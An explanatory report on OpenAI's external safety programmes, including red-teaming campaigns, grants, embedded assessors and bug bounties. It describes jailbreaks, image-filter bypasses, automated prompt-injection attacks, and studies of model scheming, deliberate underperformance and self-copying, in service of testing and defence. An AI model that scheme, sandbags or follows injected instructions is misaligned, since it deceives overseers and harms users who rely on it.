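# OpenAI's outside safety grants, red teaming and research partnerships

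## Kinds of outside safety work and what independence means

Since 2022, OpenAI has involved people from outside the company in work on the safety of its AI models. It has paid experts to probe the models before release, funded university and security researchers, run studies with US national laboratories and given independent testing organisations access to unreleased models. In November 2026 it agreed to host assessors from four organisations on its premises. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the commercial company, makes its own grants.

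Did these programmes expand independent research, or mainly supplement OpenAI's internal testing? In independent research, the outsider picks the problem and can publish the results whether or not OpenAI likes them. In supplementary testing, OpenAI sets the task and directs the work, and the outsider adds expertise or hours. Either can be described as "external collaboration" in an announcement, so that label alone does not show which kind a programme paid for.

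### From training to release

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text well. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Throughout this process, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A safety test's results strictly apply only to the checkpoint tested, since a later one may behave differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers about safety practices, OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch.

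Red teaming is a structured attempt to find harmful outputs, dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in an AI system. To find out what a model can do, rather than what it will agree to do, testers need a helpful-only model, a version that OpenAI trains to answer any request, including harmful ones. A common measure of danger is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Testers who are worried about the model's own conduct may ask for its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), that reasoning can expose deliberate underperformance on a test that might otherwise go unnoticed. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, overlaps with this testing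 but also includes theory and training methods unrelated to any particular release.

OpenAI sets its own rules for how test results affect a release decision. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each field, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs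 them during development.

Staff begin with automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the panel wants more evidence, it can order deeper study, which may involve expert red teamers and outside evaluators. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, and the panel recommends deployment, further testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. Outside testing is optional throughout. OpenAI promises it only where the company judges that a deployment warrants it and where suitable testers are available.

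OpenAI releases a system card with the model, reporting its safety tests and known risks. The company has committed to disclosing the scope of testing, the results in each tracked field and its reasons for deployment, though it may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The public may see only a few lines in the card about an outside tester's work.

This sequence concentrates scrutiny just before release, and events in 2026 strained it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on September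 1, making Astra the first model at that level. By the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards.

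The change makes the timing of outsiders' access matter more. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In its view, some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

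### Four arrangements

An outside evaluator is an organisation that OpenAI does not own and that tests its models or reviews its safety evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses a system, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as an examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims that is systematic enough for others to rely on the conclusion. It places the best current practice at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Outsiders also do safety research that fits none of these categories, and their arrangements with OpenAI take four basic forms.

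A grant is money for a project that the recipient proposes. The funder doesn't direct the work day to day, and it gets findings that everyone else can use too, some goodwill, and perhaps a larger pool of trained people. The grant pays for the recipient's salaries and computing time, but doesn't by itself give access to unreleased models. The funder also limits the recipient's freedom by writing the call for proposals and picking the winners. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists grants to third parties as one of four ways to develop safety tests, along with development by governments, by governments working with contractors, and by AI companies themselves.

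In paid testing, by contrast, the company sets the question. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it offered to pay them for each project and kept the right to choose who would work on which model. A member might contribute as little as five to ten hours in a year. Members worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limited what they could say about confidential information and could bind them indefinitely. Besides pay, testers got early access to a model. OpenAI could use their findings before launch and had the main say over which ones became public. In its invitation, OpenAI described the network as a complement to third-party audits.

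In a joint study, staff from OpenAI and an outside partner work on a shared research problem. OpenAI supplies models and training runs that nobody outside could reproduce, and the partner supplies a method and ideally some scepticism. They have to agree on what the results mean. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several such studies with OpenAI. One stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming, which is the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend. Another showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

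Some outside evaluators receive access but no pay. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It accepts model access and tokens, the units developers use to meter usage, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR can then examine systems it could not otherwise reach, and OpenAI gets a judgement that carries more weight because METR is not paid for it. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program makes a similar but smaller exchange by giving researchers credits to use OpenAI's products. Government testers are publicly funded. They include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also funds safety research, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements.

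An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work on OpenAI's premises with agreed access to internal material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The term does not specify who pays the assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab takes no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, but some decline it, so a single programme can include both paid and unpaid work.

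### Five tests

An evaluator that is legally separate from OpenAI may still depend on it in ways that matter. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes evaluation as an interaction among actors with different goals, information and decision rights, and an outsider can be independent in one of those respects but not another. Four tests concern the evaluator's relationship with OpenAI: who pays, who chooses the question, who controls publication, and who can act on the result. The fifth, additionality, is whether the programme made any difference to the work.

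Payment is the most familiar concern. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards from AI developers and classed 68 percent as internal. Some of the outside evaluators had funding from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want individual auditors to hold no direct financial stake in a company they assess, and audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10 or 15 percent, which may be unworkable in a field with so few customers. Brundage and colleagues also say that pay should never depend on results, but they do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or its continued access after a harsh report. The fear of losing access also applies to unpaid evaluators such as METR.

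Outside researchers have varying degrees of control over what they study. In commissioned red teaming, OpenAI selects the model and the problem. With independent laboratories, OpenAI describes open-ended testing in which the outside team uses its own methods. This gives the team real freedom, but only with the models and information OpenAI has decided to share. Under the pilot terms, Transluce can request more access during the work, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report publicly which requests succeeded.

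A right to publish matters most when the finding is unwelcome, and a list of published reports doesn't show how many were never published. OpenAI said in its 2025 account that it reviews and approves publications from outside assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Transluce is in a stronger position because it has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Transluce may disclose whether such restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers could at least learn that something was missing.

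Outside evaluators can identify a danger, but they have no vote on whether OpenAI releases a model. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, without the Safety Advisory Group's participation if necessary. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At most, outside evaluators have a route to the people who oversee the decision. Transluce, for example, has the right to take concerns to the committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. A university researcher who publishes a paper has to hope that a developer or regulator reads it. People who are less independent of OpenAI are therefore often better placed to influence a release.

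Additionality is the extent to which a programme produced work that would not have happened without it. It can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened had OpenAI spent nothing. Grant winners have every reason to describe the money as essential. Comparing them with rejected applicants is of limited help, because a competent funder picks the stronger proposals, which might well have found money elsewhere. For commissioned testing, one would need to know what OpenAI's own staff would have done otherwise, and that information is in internal plans. Testing may also displace other safety research, if an expert drops that research to spend a month testing a model. Some indirect evidence is available, such as whether a project had begun before the award or needed access that only OpenAI could give.

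### An invented example: $100,000 spent two ways

The grant, contract and figures in this example are invented. OpenAI gives $100,000 to a university group that has proposed to study whether a model's chain of thought reflects the real causes of its answers. The money covers $60,000 for a doctoral student, $25,000 for computing and $15,000 for university overhead, and the group publishes a paper after 14 months. OpenAI spends another $100,000 to commission testing from 20 biologists, who each work 25 hours at $200 an hour, under NDA, in the month before a launch. They find 12 ways around the model's safeguards, and OpenAI closes 10 of them before release.

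| Test | University grant | Commissioned testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI, before any result exists | OpenAI, by the hour, with further contracts possible |
| Who chooses the question | The group, within OpenAI's call for proposals | OpenAI |
| Who controls publication | The group | OpenAI |
| Who can act on the result | Any developer that reads the paper, though none has to | OpenAI, before release |
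| Additionality, on the assumptions below | $30,000 of research | $70,000 of testing |

For the last row, suppose the university group had a 70 percent chance of winning the same sum elsewhere for the same project. The grant's expected addition is then 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000. Suppose also that OpenAI's staff would otherwise have done 150 of the 500 testing hours themselves. The contract then added 350 hours, worth $70,000, before allowing for what the biologists would otherwise have done with their time. So the testing ranks higher on additionality, while the grant ranks higher on choice of question and publication. If no other funder would have supported the project, the grant's expected addition rises to $100,000 and it ranks higher on additionality too, though the paper and the system card would be the same in either case. Whatever its additionality, the testing does not add to the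 research that outsiders chose.

### What supplementary testing can achieve

Commissioned work can still be as good as grant-funded work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for third-party assessment in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods, and supplementing the developer's expertise. The Forum represents companies that buy such assessments, but its point about expertise is sound regardless. A software company may not employ enough virologists, and outside virologists can find real flaws whether they are paid by the company or funded by a grant.

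Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can counter two weaknesses inside the company. Staff who work closely together can talk themselves out of doubts, and launch dates put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. The paper points to problems that AISI and CAISI found in pre-release testing and that developers then fixed. Grants improve safety more slowly. They can pay for methods that work on every company's models and for research into questions that no product team has a reason to ask, but the answer may come too late, several models after the one that prompted the question.

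Full independence is also sometimes impractical. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to train dangerous abilities into versions of it to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few other organisations have the equipment or skill to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final training procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected others.

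## Outside experts as red teamers, 2022 to 2024

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, a system that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI dates its external red teaming from the launch of DALL·E 2 in its own account of its methods, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). One of the researchers' main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first, and OpenAI agreed, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). About 400 employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists got access, for non-commercial use only. By contrast, OpenAI had let vetted companies use its earlier text generator, GPT-3, commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias.

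The red team's advice therefore concerned both who could use the product and how it behaved. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was already leaning towards a limited release.

The testers also found that they could get past the filters meant to stop sexually explicit pictures by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones. *DALL·E 2*, an issue of the newsletter Year 2049, gives the example of ketchup for blood. OpenAI strengthened its defences before deployment.

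Bias was harder to fix. Vox reported that when OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, DALL·E 2 produced fewer pictures of women overall. After the limited preview began in April, OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter" that specify no race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users in an internal evaluation were then 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI credited the preview with improving its understanding of the system's limits, so the small red team was not its only source of information.

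### What the GPT-4 testers found

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports more than 50 of them, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education and healthcare. Most worked with an early version that could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, then with later versions as OpenAI added protections. OpenAI had found that the model was too awkward for subject experts to use effectively before any tuning.

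In the weapons tests, the experts chose a set of questions and researched them both with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the work, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. It was best at finding public but hard-to-find information and explaining it in terms a non-expert could follow. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer, multi-step answers were more likely to be vague or wrong. OpenAI did not report the number of questions or participants in this early, informal measurement of uplift, so it is unclear how typical a reduction of several hours was.

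Cybersecurity experts reported that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities when the source code was short enough, but that it was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Once a tester had supplied background on the target, it wrote convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up information.

A chemistry tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules, planning syntheses and checking whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternatives that were available to buy. The tester then tried to buy one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, which few automated tests would have revealed could happen. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised an academic customer or made a mistake.

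In the same exercise, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI also recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how the launch might intensify a race among AI developers. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay.

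OpenAI used the red teamers' findings to choose which automated tests to build and which safeguards to keep, and included some of their prompts in GPT-4's training. During that training, another copy of GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric that distinguished plain refusals from evasive ones and safe answers from harmful ones. The grades became part of the reward in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to request harmful material and for helping with prompts known to be safe.

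OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. The red team cannot be credited with all of that drop, because most of the prompts in the training set came from ordinary users who had consented, and the comparison is between two different models. The safeguards remained brittle, and users could still defeat them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One of the most effective was an instruction placed in the system message, the text a developer uses to set up the model. In a later edition of the card, OpenAI thanked the software engineer Shane Jones for publicly identifying that GPT-4 sometimes forwarded image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English.

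OpenAI disclosed that most of its testers had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It acknowledged that this probably steered testing toward risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind, and affected how testers probed the model's politics and values. OpenAI also chose the areas to test, based on known problems with language models and growing user interest.

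### The Red Teaming Network

Up to this point, OpenAI had assembled a new group for each major launch. In September 2023 it announced the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could draw on at any stage of a model's development. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry, finance and cybersecurity to anthropology, child safety and linguistics. It wanted people with demonstrated expertise and no conflicts of interest who, where possible, spoke more than one language. It gave priority to geographic diversity and did not require experience with AI. These criteria addressed several of the biases it had acknowledged in the GPT-4 group.

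Members worked under an NDA but could keep publishing their own research. OpenAI would normally publish a project's findings in its system cards and blog posts. It also promised that members could discuss red teaming practices and findings with one another between commissioned campaigns. Those discussions could have helped outsiders develop their own questions, though OpenAI offered no budget or publication for them.

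The announcement contains no figures for membership or spending, but the time commitment was small. If 100 members each gave ten hours in a year, for example, they would supply 1,000 hours, about half of one full-time employee's year. Some presumably gave much more during a campaign.

Applications closed on December 1, 2023. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI said it might open another round "in the near future". The later version of the page omits that phrase and records no second round.

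### How a campaign works

Ahmad and colleagues published their account of the method in November 2024. They define a campaign as a specifically scoped effort to test one model, system or issue. OpenAI staff begin by asking what they do not know about the model and what harms to expect, including who might be harmed and by whom or what. The answers determine whom they invite. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it looked more for experience with misinformation and bias. Staff set the initial priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside experts then refine or widen the list.

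Staff next decide which version of the model the testers will see, and each option has a drawback. An early checkpoint without safeguards can reveal the model's capabilities, but it may perform poorly, and OpenAI may have changed it before anyone can use the findings. A version with partial safeguards allows testing of refusals, but it still differs from what the public will get. Only the released product has every protection, including account monitoring and enforcement, but users already have access to it by the time testers do.

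Testers receive instructions and access to the model. In exploratory work they may choose what to test, while a structured campaign gives them fixed topics and threats. Some use an API, which lets their own programs send prompts in bulk. Others use the consumer product, or a platform that shows several answers side by side and asks set questions about them. These choices affect what testers find. A tester in a chat window is more likely to find something unexpected than one filling in a form, but the form produces data that is easier to compare.

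Testers record each finding in an agreed format that usually includes the prompt, the model's answer, a category, a severity rating and notes on how they judged it. OpenAI then decides whether its policies cover the example and whether the model broke them. If no policy applies, staff can write one or change what they want the model to do. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers may judge an example differently from OpenAI, which makes the decision.

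Finally, staff turn the best material into tests they can easily repeat on later models. For DALL·E 3, testers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts similar to theirs. An automated classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 refused the bad ones or rewrote them adequately.

The GPT-4 campaign is one of the clearer cases in which work that OpenAI commissioned led to something independent researchers could use. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. OpenAI built further evaluations of whether one model could compress or encrypt a message for another to recover. A test matching that description appears in OpenAI's open-source Evals collection, where anyone can run it.

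### GPT-4o and the copied voice

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in and produces speech without converting it to or from text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. It lists 26 fields of expertise for them, the same ones in the same order as OpenAI's call for the Red Teaming Network. The network therefore probably supplied many of the red teamers, although the card's description of the campaign does not mention it.

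Testing ran from early March to late June 2024, in four phases.

| Phase | Testers | Version tested | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Single exchanges, with text and audio in and audio and text out |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Single and longer conversations, with images added as input |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Longer conversations, with images added as output |
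| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Real-time voice and video conversations in the iPhone app |

The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part in more than one. A few people saw the model early, when there was most time to change it, and larger groups joined once it resembled the product. This design follows the trade-off between early and later versions that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

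One discovery was that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, without being asked to. The obvious dangers were fraud and impersonation, but OpenAI also treated the behaviour as a product fault because the assistant was supposed to keep to a preset voice. Staff could therefore test whether the output matched that voice.

During GPT-4o's training, the examples of good answers all used the voice sample that OpenAI had supplied to the model. In the finished product, GPT-4o could use only certain preselected voices, and a separate classifier compared the output with the selected voice. The system ended the conversation if the speaker no longer matched.

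OpenAI tested the classifier on samples of its other preset voices, a range of human voices and recordings in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. In its internal evaluations, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, a recall of 1.0, both in English and in other languages. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, meaning that about 4% and 5% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might cut off too many non-English conversations.

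The flaw remained in the model, and the safeguard worked by catching it when it occurred. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI for the test results, since it wrote the test, ran it and judged which deviations were "meaningful". Still, OpenAI had a working safeguard only months after a tester's odd recording.

Other findings had less effect. Background noise, echoes and interruptions appeared to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards, but OpenAI described the evidence as anecdotal and said its remedies were still in development. Testers also got the model to recite false information and conspiracy theories, and some worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive. OpenAI measured this risk and judged its importance itself, citing its own persuasion study, in which speech scored no higher than Low on the scale it then used.

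### Objections from testers, artists and scholars

Nathan Labenz, one of the GPT-4 testers, came to doubt that the findings were reaching the people in charge. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he wrote that he consulted friends in AI safety research about what he had seen in 2022. They told him that OpenAI's board included serious people who would act, and put him in touch with one of them. By his account, the board member knew little about GPT-4. Labenz wrote that the board did not know about the model's jailbreaks and had not tried it before its early release.

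Labenz first released his account on November 22, 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, which later interviewed him on its podcast. The board had just dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though Labenz doubted that his conversation had been the cause. His account relies on one participant's memory, mostly of a single conversation, so it is weak evidence about the whole board.

OpenAI had given its own account months earlier in the GPT-4 system card, which describes repeated rounds of testing with new safeguards added between them. Staff were therefore evidently responding to what testers sent. Both accounts may be accurate, because staff can fix a model while the directors, who can overrule a release, hear little about its problems. Labenz had to reach a director through friends, whereas the assessors of 2026 have a formal route to a board committee.

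On November 26, 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public through a page on Hugging Face. In an open letter, they said OpenAI had promised to treat them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners. They accused it of using hundreds of artists for unpaid testing and feedback, and of using their names to make Sora look good for art. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve their Sora videos before they could share them. OpenAI suspended access within hours and replied that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

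That reply addresses the suggestion that OpenAI had made the artists take part, but not their complaint about money. Five days earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had listed fair compensation among the steps that protect red teamers from harm, and OpenAI had promised to pay members of its network for every project. The Sora programme apparently mixed testing with promotion, and the artists were bound by confidentiality as network members were, but without the pay. Anyone using the number of "outside testers" to measure independent scrutiny would have to decide whether to include the artists.

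Scholars complain more broadly that companies use the term "red teaming" so loosely that it can give false assurance. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, urged clearer terminology in 2023. OpenAI cited her advice in the GPT-4 card and its call for the network and said it was working on better terms, but kept "red team" for simplicity. Other academic critics accept that the practice can help a company find flaws privately. They argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but do little.

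A red team can prove that a flaw exists, but its results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. If an auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and finds no harmful answers, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. Finding no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts chosen by red teamers supports no such estimate, because nobody knows how those prompts relate to everyone else's. Readers can only judge how hard skilled people looked, and for that they need to know the testers' hours, access and instructions. System cards give some of this information. The GPT-4o card, for example, gives the number of testers in each phase but not the hours they worked.

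OpenAI doesn't dispute the main point. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is no panacea and that results may go out of date when a model changes. They warn that testers with research or business interests can gain an advantage from early access, and that the work can expose people to psychological harm or spread dangerous techniques. Perhaps their most important concession is that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. The network had neither, and in 2023 and 2024 no outside body set the thresholds for OpenAI's releases. OpenAI called the network a complement to third-party audits, but it was worth less because those audits were missing.

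### Automated attackers and the network after 2024

Red teaming by experts is slow and costly, and Ahmad and colleagues expected automated methods to let people spend their time where it mattered most. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a companion paper OpenAI published the same day, addresses the tendency of automated attackers either to repeat an attack that worked or to produce novel attacks that failed.

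In this method, one language model brainstorms goals for an attack, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and writes criteria for judging whether an attack has achieved each goal. OpenAI then trains a separate attacking model by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the attacker is rewarded when the target's answer meets the criteria for that goal or triggers OpenAI's content filters. It gets more reward for attacks that differ from its earlier attempts. Without this extra reward, the attacker could keep earning reward by repeating one successful prompt.

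Under this arrangement, machines take over much of the repetitive work, since they can produce thousands of variations on a known problem. People remain important for noticing problems that nobody has yet defined. For example, an automated attacker could have searched for more cases of GPT-4o copying a voice only after someone had recognised the imitation as a fault. Ahmad and colleagues also expected the remaining human work to require more expertise, because fewer people can judge whether an advanced answer in a field such as biology is dangerous or merely wrong.

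By mid-2026, machines had also overtaken people at some of the work of devising attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a group of defending models, using computing power comparable to some of its largest post-training runs. The model specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file to hijack an AI system that reads it. When OpenAI gave GPT-Red and human red teamers the same scenarios against its GPT-5.1 model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent and the people in 13 percent.

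The scenarios specified the goal in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-Red would discover an unfamiliar kind of harm. But it can invent new methods of attack. An early version fooled a model with text that imitated the model's own chain of thought. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 at rates reaching 95 percent or more, and OpenAI had brought the rate below 10 percent by the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

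OpenAI said in the same July 2026 post that it would continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. The post did not give the number of outside testers or mention the Red Teaming Network. The network's own page does not list how many projects OpenAI has called on members for, so these sources do not show how many of the major models of 2025 and 2026, if any, a member who joined in 2023 would have tested.

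## Cybersecurity grants, bug bounties and access for researchers, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, three months before it announced the Red Teaming Network, OpenAI launched a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program. Applicants proposed their own projects, whereas members of the network would test what OpenAI assigned them. OpenAI offered awards in steps of $10,000, as cash, API credits or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical tools and methods for defending computer systems and would not consider offensive projects. It gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work with the public.

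The call for proposals suggested topics such as patching software automatically, sorting security alerts and protecting data while a graphics processor works on it. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), the company picked the winners at its sole discretion, and grantees could spend the award only on the approved project. Applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals. The terms gave OpenAI no right to approve publications, and grantees had more freedom than its commissioned red teamers to choose their research questions and publish their results.

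Applying for a grant carried a small risk. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* asks for a proposal of up to 3,000 words and requires applicants to acknowledge that the company may develop or fund a similar or identical idea without them. A company that receives many proposals has good reason to include this term, since some will resemble work already under way, but a start-up that applied would be giving its plans to a possible competitor.

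By June 2024 the programme had received more than 600 applications. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), it had reviewed over a thousand by March 2025 and funded 28 projects, an acceptance rate below 3 percent. An equal split of the original $1 million would have given each project about $36,000, enough for a pilot study or part of a doctoral student's salary. The undated application form refers to "thousands of applications", so the total apparently kept growing.

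OpenAI also introduced microgrants in March 2025, which paid for quick experiments entirely in API credits. It next expanded the grant programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), committing $10 million, again in credits and ten times the original fund. It wanted teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Such teams probably already had their salaries covered. A new research group with a good idea but no staff would have found $50,000 in cash more useful than a much larger sum in credits.

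### What the grants produced

OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the funded projects. Some were not research in the usual sense. For example, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro created a workshop and free tools that taught journalists and investigators of atrocity crimes to use language models. Three of the other recipients have published work on the problems OpenAI described.

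David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, studied defences against prompt injection. In *StruQ* (2024), Sizhe Chen, Wagner and colleagues put the developer's instructions and the untrusted data in separate channels. They then trained models to follow only the developer's instructions, using examples in which the data contained stray instructions. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time against these models, but one type of computer-optimised attack still worked more than half the time.

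This work was relevant to OpenAI because its agents read web pages and files written by strangers. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a related method that trains models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI later said the grants had given it "critical insights" in areas including prompt injection, but did not identify a product change that came from the Berkeley project.

At Boston University, Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini, Ayse Coskun and colleagues measured whether language models could recognise security flaws in code. They ran eight models on 228 code scenarios and checked the models' reasoning as well as their answers. Even the best models of the time were easily confused, and renaming functions or variables alone led to wrong answers in 26 percent of cases. The paper appeared in December 2023, only six months after the grant programme opened, so the group may well have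 begun before it had OpenAI's money. It is therefore doubtful that this paper depended on the grant, though the money could have paid for later work.

OpenAI could use such a test to find weaknesses in a product it wanted to build. By April 2026, its Codex Security tool, which scans code and proposes repairs, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The Boston group's scores are therefore long out of date, but researchers can apply its method to newer models by changing irrelevant details and checking whether the answer changes.

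The company Mithril Security built a proof of concept for running language models inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its administrator should not be able to inspect. It based the protection on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, and published its code and a description of the design. OpenAI's original list of ideas had included this kind of protection for graphics processors, and any provider that handles confidential data could use it.

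All three projects addressed problems that OpenAI shared with many other organisations, and the results were also available to those organisations. None of the eight descriptions includes an outside audit of OpenAI's own safeguards. The programme supported research that outsiders designed, but in a field where their success was likely to help the company.

### Bounties pay for results

A grant holder gets money before knowing what the research will find, while a bug bounty hunter gets paid only after reporting a flaw that the company accepts. The company also decides which flaws are in scope and how serious each one is. In a hypothetical case, a researcher who spends 100 hours looking for a flaw worth $20,000, with a one in ten chance of finding it, can expect an average of $2,000, or $20 an hour, but will most likely get nothing. Bounties are cheap for the company and work well for flaws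 that an outsider can demonstrate, but they give little support to a long study that might conclude that a safeguard works.

OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The bounty covers conventional flaws in the company's products and infrastructure, such as ways to see another customer's data. The top reward was $20,000 until March 2025, when OpenAI raised it to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. In November 2026 the company raised ordinary rewards as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, before bonuses for clear reports and repeat contributors.

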